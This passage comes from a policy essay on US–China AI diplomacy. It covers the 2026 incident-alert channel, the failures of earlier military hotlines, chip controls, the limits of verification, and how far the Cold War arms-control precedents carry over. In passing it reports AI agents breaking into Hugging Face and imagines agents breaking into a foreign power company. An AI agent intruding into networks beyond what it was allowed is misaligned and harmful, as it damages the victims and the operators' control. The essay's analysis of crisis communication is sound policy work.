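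Xi might have agreed to something like this in private, as he did with the nuclear statement in 2024, even though China had not endorsed the texts of the last two summits on military AI. But Bessent was listing the achievements of Trump's trip, and Xi may have expressed support for a general principle that Bessent then described as an agreement. By 28 November, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

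It is also doubtful that the separate November session of the AI dialogue took place, since neither government is publicly known to have reported one. They may have counted the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange, but that lasted only an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The leaders also discussed trade, Iran and Taiwan, which would have left little time to compare methods for testing AI models.

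### Who would answer an alert

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the incident channel's staff and the steps that would follow an alert were not public. They were still not public in early December. Bessent led the American side of the negotiations, but he runs the Treasury, and whoever received an alert would need to understand what the model had done, know which networks to protect, and be able to reach the right people at any hour. On the American side alone, this could involve the White House, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the company that made the model.

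The value of an alert will depend partly on when it arrives. An American company's AI agents might break into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If Washington warns Beijing before Chinese engineers notice the break-in, it admits a failure that it might have hidden. A government that had ordered the attack would be unlikely to do that, so the warning is good evidence of an accident. If Washington calls only after the Chinese have traced the attack to American servers, it has much less to lose by calling it an accident, and a government that had ordered the attack would say the same.

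Early warnings are also the hardest to send. The company may not yet know what happened, and its lawyers may advise it to say nothing. Officials may worry that describing the flaw would help Chinese hackers use it elsewhere. Unless the governments agree in advance on what a first message must contain, officials will probably wait until they know more, and a later warning is less convincing.

False or trivial alerts would be a problem too. If each government reported every break-in that involved an AI tool, the staff would soon stop treating alerts as urgent, but if the governments reported only disasters, the staff would have no practice when one came. Regular test messages, like those on the Washington–Moscow line, and a few exercises would help.

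### The record of the military hotlines

The United States and China have had direct lines for crises since 1998, when they set up one between their presidents. These lines have often failed when Washington most wanted to use them. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided in 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to get someone to take his calls, even though he was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers.

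In 2008 the two defence ministries agreed to set up the Defense Telephone Link. In practice, one side asks for a call and the other decides whether to accept. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. Chinese officers reportedly did not return American calls in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. China's defence ministry said it had refused the American call during the balloon dispute of 2023 because Washington had not created a proper atmosphere.

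That explanation suggests that the equipment worked and the refusal was political. Chinese officials have sometimes compared crisis hotlines to a seat belt for a speeding driver. They believe American ships and aircraft should not be so close to China's coast, and that safer encounters would become more frequent. A Chinese officer also needs approval from superiors before discussing an incident with an American, which takes time in a crisis.

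The lines have sometimes worked. General Milley spoke to his Chinese counterpart during the war scare of 2020. In September 2024, after Biden and Xi had agreed to restore military contacts, the American commander for the Indo-Pacific held a video call with the Chinese commander responsible for the South China Sea. But both sides had wanted and arranged these calls.

The AI channel could avoid some of this trouble. The recipient can read a written alert without replying, whereas a warning by telephone gets through only if someone answers. Beijing also has less reason to refuse a warning about a runaway model, because accepting it would not mean accepting American patrols near Taiwan. That objection would apply again if the incident involved a military drone near the Chinese coast.

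### Chips, rules and warm words

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also covered data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Xi still met Trump at the airport, an honour he had not given any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

The chip controls broke no known promise about AI safety, but they are a serious obstacle to Chinese trust because they limit the computing power Chinese companies have for building advanced models. A Chinese negotiator who hears an American proposal to test models before release may suspect that it is also meant to hold back Chinese companies. Bessent gave this suspicion some support in his CNBC interview when he said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories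 to stay ahead. He also insisted that competition would not affect the agreement on military decisions.

China also limits its dependence on American technology. Washington has been willing to license the H200, one of Nvidia's older advanced chips, but Lee writes that Beijing slowed purchases while officials argued about relying on an American supplier. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s.

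Still, the talks survived the chip dispute, unlike the cyber working group, which Beijing suspended after the 2014 indictments. This is modest evidence that both governments now see more value in continuing to talk. The two leaders' personal relationship may also have helped. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", which offers little reassurance about what will happen when one of them leaves office.

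Trump's opposition to global rules is easier to reconcile with the September agreements. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, had already written that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two governments can warn each other about accidents without a global regulator. But agreeing on common tests for new models seems harder if one of them doesn't want to require such tests at home. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

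### How far each agreement got

| | Did officials or leaders meet? | Did participants change their minds? | Did a government change its policy? | Could the other side rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commercial hacking, 2015** | Yes | No clear evidence | Yes, and Chinese hacking fell | In part, for a few years |
| **Geneva talks, 2024** | Yes | No sign of it | No | There was nothing to rely on |
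| **Nuclear statement, 2024** | Yes | Unknown | Yes, China took a new public position | Only through self-interest, since neither can check |
| **AI dialogue, 2026** | Once, in New York | Beijing's view of the risk had changed beforehand | Yes, both agreed to regular talks | Not yet; no separate November session is known |
| **Incident channel, 2026** | Yes, to agree on it | Unknown | Yes, on paper | Not yet; no known staff, tests or definition of an incident |
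| **Humans in military decisions, 2026** | Yes | Unknown | Only according to Bessent | No; there is no published text |

There is least evidence on whether participants changed their minds. Officials rarely describe in public how a foreign counterpart persuaded them, and they have good reasons not to. Outsiders can see a government's calculations change in two cases, one in 2015 and one in 2026. The threat of sanctions explains the first change better than anything said at a meeting, and the release of Mythos does the same for the second. In both cases, the meetings then turned the change into an agreement.

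Trump and Xi planned to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If Xi accepted the principle that Bessent described, the two governments could publish one sentence about it in English and Chinese, as they did for the dialogue and the incident channel in September. They could also name the offices that will send and receive alerts without either government giving up a technological advantage.

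## Where the Cold War comparison holds and where it fails

An agreement like Incidents at Sea worked less well between the United States and China, perhaps because they disagreed about where American ships should be, whereas the Cold War navies did not. A precedent is good evidence only if the conditions that made it work are also present in the new case, and for AI only some of them are.

### What an inspector could see

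In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) places advanced AI somewhere between missile silos, which satellites could count, and biological weapons, which are hard to tell apart from ordinary biotechnology. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so a rival can probably find the building. But the same chips may also serve ordinary customers or an intelligence agency.

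The finished model is even harder to inspect. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign on the same day, and that an inspector would see no difference in the equipment.

Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain amount of computation and let each other monitor it. Monitors would want to know how many chips each country has, how it connects them and what they are running. This information would also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power in a war. A government that fears this will hand over less, which leaves its rival with more doubt. Opponents of the agreement can then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which require even more access.

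A limit on computation would also become outdated. Suppose an agreement covers training runs above eight units of computation, and each year better methods halve the computation needed to train a given model. After three years, a model that once took eight units would take one, and nobody would have to declare it.

Unofficial dialogues could help with the technical part of this problem. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades testing ways to verify a complete nuclear test ban before governments agreed on one. He suggests that national or unofficial exercises could begin similar work on AI, though it would have to go much faster.

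### Companies, and countries other than the two

The American and Soviet governments owned their missiles, so they could carry out an agreement themselves, but companies build most of the advanced AI. In 2023, firms produced 51 notable models and governments produced two (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*). *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of these companies to an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. One person can decide to release a model, although the harm comes later, when other people misuse it.

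Governments still have a lot of power over these companies. According to Dodge and Hochberg, a vaguely worded letter from the Commerce Department was enough to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. The bigger difficulty is that officials depend on the companies to explain what needs restraining. The Carnegie Endowment recommends bringing the companies' expertise into the US–China talks while staying alert to their commercial interests.

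The number of countries involved is less of a problem than it may seem. Cold War limits on nuclear weapons were mainly between the United States and the Soviet Union. According to the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, this was workable because China and the other nuclear powers had much smaller forces. The United States and China dominate AI computing power in a similar way. Nuclear weapons have since become harder for two countries to manage. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes a world of three nuclear "peers" in which the old treaty model is unlikely to work. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026.

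But two countries can control only the most advanced models, and only for a while. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that others, including makers of open models, would match its Mythos model within six to 18 months. After that, even perfect cooperation between the United States and China might not stop a criminal group from using such a model.

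### Speed, trade and the hope of winning

The first strategic arms talks took 30 months to produce a treaty. If negotiators took that long to agree on limits for models like Mythos, open versions would probably be available before they finished. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* estimates that a new military capability generally took about a decade to reach the battlefield during the Cold War, whereas new AI capabilities appear every few months.

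Rules about conduct stay useful longer than limits on technology. Klyman and Piliero think the Incidents at Sea agreement lasted partly because it regulated how crews behaved, regardless of what ships they had. A duty to report AI accidents could similarly stay the same as models improve.

Trade has more mixed effects. Nuclear weapons earned their owners little money, so limiting them did not threaten a large civilian industry. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that commercial competition would drive AI forward even if governments restrained military competition, and vice versa. Trade also gives each country something to bargain with. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) recommends that Washington threaten to restrict trade unless China accepts a deal for both countries to slow down. China could retaliate, since it has a near monopoly on some of the metals that chipmakers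 need.

The most important difference from the Cold War may be that leaders today think they can win. According to ChinaTalk, serious arms negotiations began when the Soviet Union had almost caught up with the United States and neither country could expect to survive a nuclear war. President Trump, by contrast, has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Anthropic wants American policy to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

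A small change to the earlier example of two governments shows why this matters. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to a government. Racing while its rival holds back is normally worth 3, but would be worth 10 if it produced a permanent lead. If the chance of a permanent lead is *q*, racing is worth 3(1 − *q*) + 10*q*, or 3 + 7*q*, which is more than 4 whenever *q* is above 1/7. A leader who sees a 15% chance of a permanent lead would therefore do better by racing, even against a rival certain to hold back.

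More trust can't solve that problem, but a better understanding of what a lead in AI is worth might. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that even one crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception. If experts from both countries came to doubt that a lead would last, and convinced their leaders, restraint would become easier to justify. Pugwash scientists made a similar argument when they told Soviet colleagues that missile defences would not make anyone safer.

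### Who can reach the leaders

Evangelista's "paradox of state strength" is that a few scientists, once persuaded, could reach the Soviet leadership. This may also apply to China, which is centralised. Scientists such as Zheng Nanning brief its leaders, and many of the Chinese organisations in unofficial dialogues have official ties.

However, Zheng had not signed any of the scientists' joint statements when he briefed the Politburo. Some Soviet scientists at Pugwash and related meetings were close to their country's nuclear programme, while most Chinese participants in AI dialogues don't build advanced models. China's leaders can also get advice from companies and ministries. Evangelista's argument probably still applies to someone Xi trusts, but there is no public evidence that a foreign dialogue has changed such a person's mind.

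Personal access also matters a great deal in Washington. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May 2026 that would set up voluntary government reviews of new AI models. According to a Politico report that Ferguson cites, the White House postponed it at the last moment because David Sacks, its former AI czar, objected. Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. Sacks seems to have influenced that decision more than any unofficial dialogue is known to have influenced American AI policy.

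This makes Washington look a little more like the system Evangelista described, but the people with access are usually not in the dialogues. Jerome Wiesner moved from Doty's circle into Kennedy's White House, but a former Biden official leads the American team in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which probably doesn't help the team with Trump. Edelman, another member, said on the Brookings podcast that an unofficial dialogue can never claim more access than official talks, but he hopes it can contribute better ideas.

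So even if Chinese participants persuade the American ones of something, the White House may never hear about it. That strengthens the case for Founders Pledge's suggestion to invite more conservatives, particularly people whom Trump's advisers already consult.

### What another forum adds

When Pugwash began in 1957, American and Soviet scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear weapons. Today, American and Chinese AI researchers read each other's papers and use each other's open models. Many Chinese researchers have studied or worked in the United States, including Yao, who taught at Princeton before moving to Tsinghua. There are also a dozen series of unofficial dialogues between China and the West.

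Another forum on technical safety would therefore probably add less than Pugwash did. Experts may also need less persuading now. In the essays by Xiao and colleagues, a participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue writes that many experts on both sides already have similar concerns about where AI is heading. In 1964, by contrast, Soviet scientists at first rejected the American argument against missile defences.

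Scientific papers help much less with military questions. China has published little about how its armed forces use AI, and a Chinese general won't find answers to his objections in an American journal. Ordinary contact could also shrink, as it did when Washington barred foreigners from some of Anthropic's models and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.

The value of a new forum therefore depends on whom it brings together. A thirteenth series of meetings with the same professors would add little. But the engineers who would investigate an AI accident in each country may never have met, and introducing them could be as useful as the early Pugwash meetings were.

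### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Writers who compare AI to nuclear weapons often draw different lessons from the comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use it. Some propose international inspectors, others a new form of deterrence, and others domestic rules for companies. An objection to one of these uses may not apply to the rest.

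Horowitz and Kahn mainly object to an international AI agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Nuclear inspection works because a country can't make a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to get. They argue that AI has no such ingredient. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have taken many to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number needed.

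Klyman and Piliero also reject much of the nuclear comparison, but they see the need for advanced chips as one useful similarity. Both pairs of writers have a point, because chip controls can slow a country down, as the large American lead in computing power suggests, but they can't keep a model from spreading once anyone can download it.

The analogy is more useful for communication in a crisis. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, recommends following the 1963 hotline and a 1971 agreement on accidents involving nuclear weapons. Christian Ruhl manages a Founders Pledge fund that has paid for research on a related idea, so he is not a neutral judge. But his proposal assumes only that accidents can happen and that a rival might mistake one for an attack, so AI doesn't have to resemble a bomb for it to apply. Lonergan likewise treats the agreements of September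 2026 as confidence-building measures, because they don't limit AI or include any verification.

A more serious disagreement is about what China wants. Ferguson agrees with Dodge and Hochberg that China is behind in AI, but they draw opposite conclusions. Ferguson compares the American lead to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He thinks China needs an agreement now because it fears what the Americans could do with their advantage. Dodge and Hochberg think China wants an agreement to slow the Americans down while it cheats.

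Ferguson says that the Soviets would not discuss arms limits until they had caught up, which is a difficulty for his own argument. Hatz describes an earlier example, when the United States proposed in 1946 to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. One study in her review concludes that Moscow rejected the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Beijing could reject an AI agreement for the same reason. However, Dodge and Hochberg offer no direct evidence that Beijing plans to cheat. Beijing could weaken their case by letting foreigners monitor some of its computing centres. If it wanted limits but refused all monitoring, their suspicion would look more reasonable.

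### Naval, biological and cyber precedents

Naval agreements are a better model for accidents involving AI than nuclear treaties are. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), which covers uncrewed military systems in the Indo-Pacific, refers to rules that rivals agreed on in earlier periods of tension. The comparison is closest for drones at sea, where both sides can see much of what happened. The comparison is weaker for an AI system that breaks into a computer network, because the victim may not know who sent it.

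Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draw on the talks held under the 1998 US–China maritime agreement. They find that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. Much the same features kept the American–Soviet naval reviews going. But US and Chinese military aircraft collided in mid-air in 2001, three years after the agreement, so talks can last without preventing the accidents they address.

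The Biological Weapons Convention is mainly a warning for AI agreements. The Soviet Union violated it for years, and a promise about what AI software will never do would be almost as hard to check as a promise about what happens in a laboratory.

Klyman and Piliero propose another precedent for limits on using AI in influence operations, the 2015 agreement on commercial hacking. In 2015, though, private firms could count break-ins and Obama could threaten sanctions. A similar promise about AI-written propaganda would be much harder to enforce unless someone can reliably trace the propaganda to a government.

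| Condition | Cold War case | AI case | Does the lesson transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Satellites saw silos; seismometers detected most tests | Large computing centres are visible, but their use and the software are not | Partly, for large training runs |
| **Ownership** | Governments owned the weapons | Companies build most models, though governments can restrict them | Partly, if companies take part |
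| **Number of parties** | Two countries had most of the weapons | Two countries have most of the computing power, but models spread | Yes for the most advanced models; no for misuse of older ones |
| **Pace** | About a decade for a new capability | A few months | No for technical limits; yes for rules of conduct |
| **Economic ties** | Arms limits threatened little civilian business | Limits could cost companies a great deal, but trade gives each side leverage | Mostly no |
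| **Hope of winning** | Serious talks came near parity | Some leaders expect a decisive lead | No, unless that belief changes |
| **Access in Moscow or Beijing** | A few scientists could reach the leadership | Some scientists brief leaders, but few known links run through dialogues | Possibly |
| **Access in Washington** | Some arms control experts became presidential advisers | Trump listens to people who rarely attend dialogues | Only with different participants |
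| **Other contact** | Almost none in 1957 | Extensive in science, limited in military affairs | Less for technical safety, more for military AI |
| **Accidents** | Both navies had crews at risk and could see what happened | Both countries are at risk, but the cause may be unclear | Yes for drones at sea; partly for cyber incidents |
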